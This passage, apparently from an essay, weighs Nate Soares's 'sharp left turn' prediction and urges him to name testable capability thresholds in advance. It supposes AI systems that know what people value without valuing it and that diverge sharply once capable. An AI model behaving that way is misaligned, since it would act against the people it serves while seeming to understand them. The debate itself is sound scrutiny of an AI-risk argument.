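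Soares says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He reasonably doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, because a system can know what people value without valuing it. But he describes the thresholds only as something he hopes to recognise when he sees them. He also admits that people who doubt him now may see nothing to persuade them until it is too late. His prediction would be easier to test if he named the thresholds in advance, such as a system that runs a research laboratory for a year without supervision, and said what behaviour he expects at each one.
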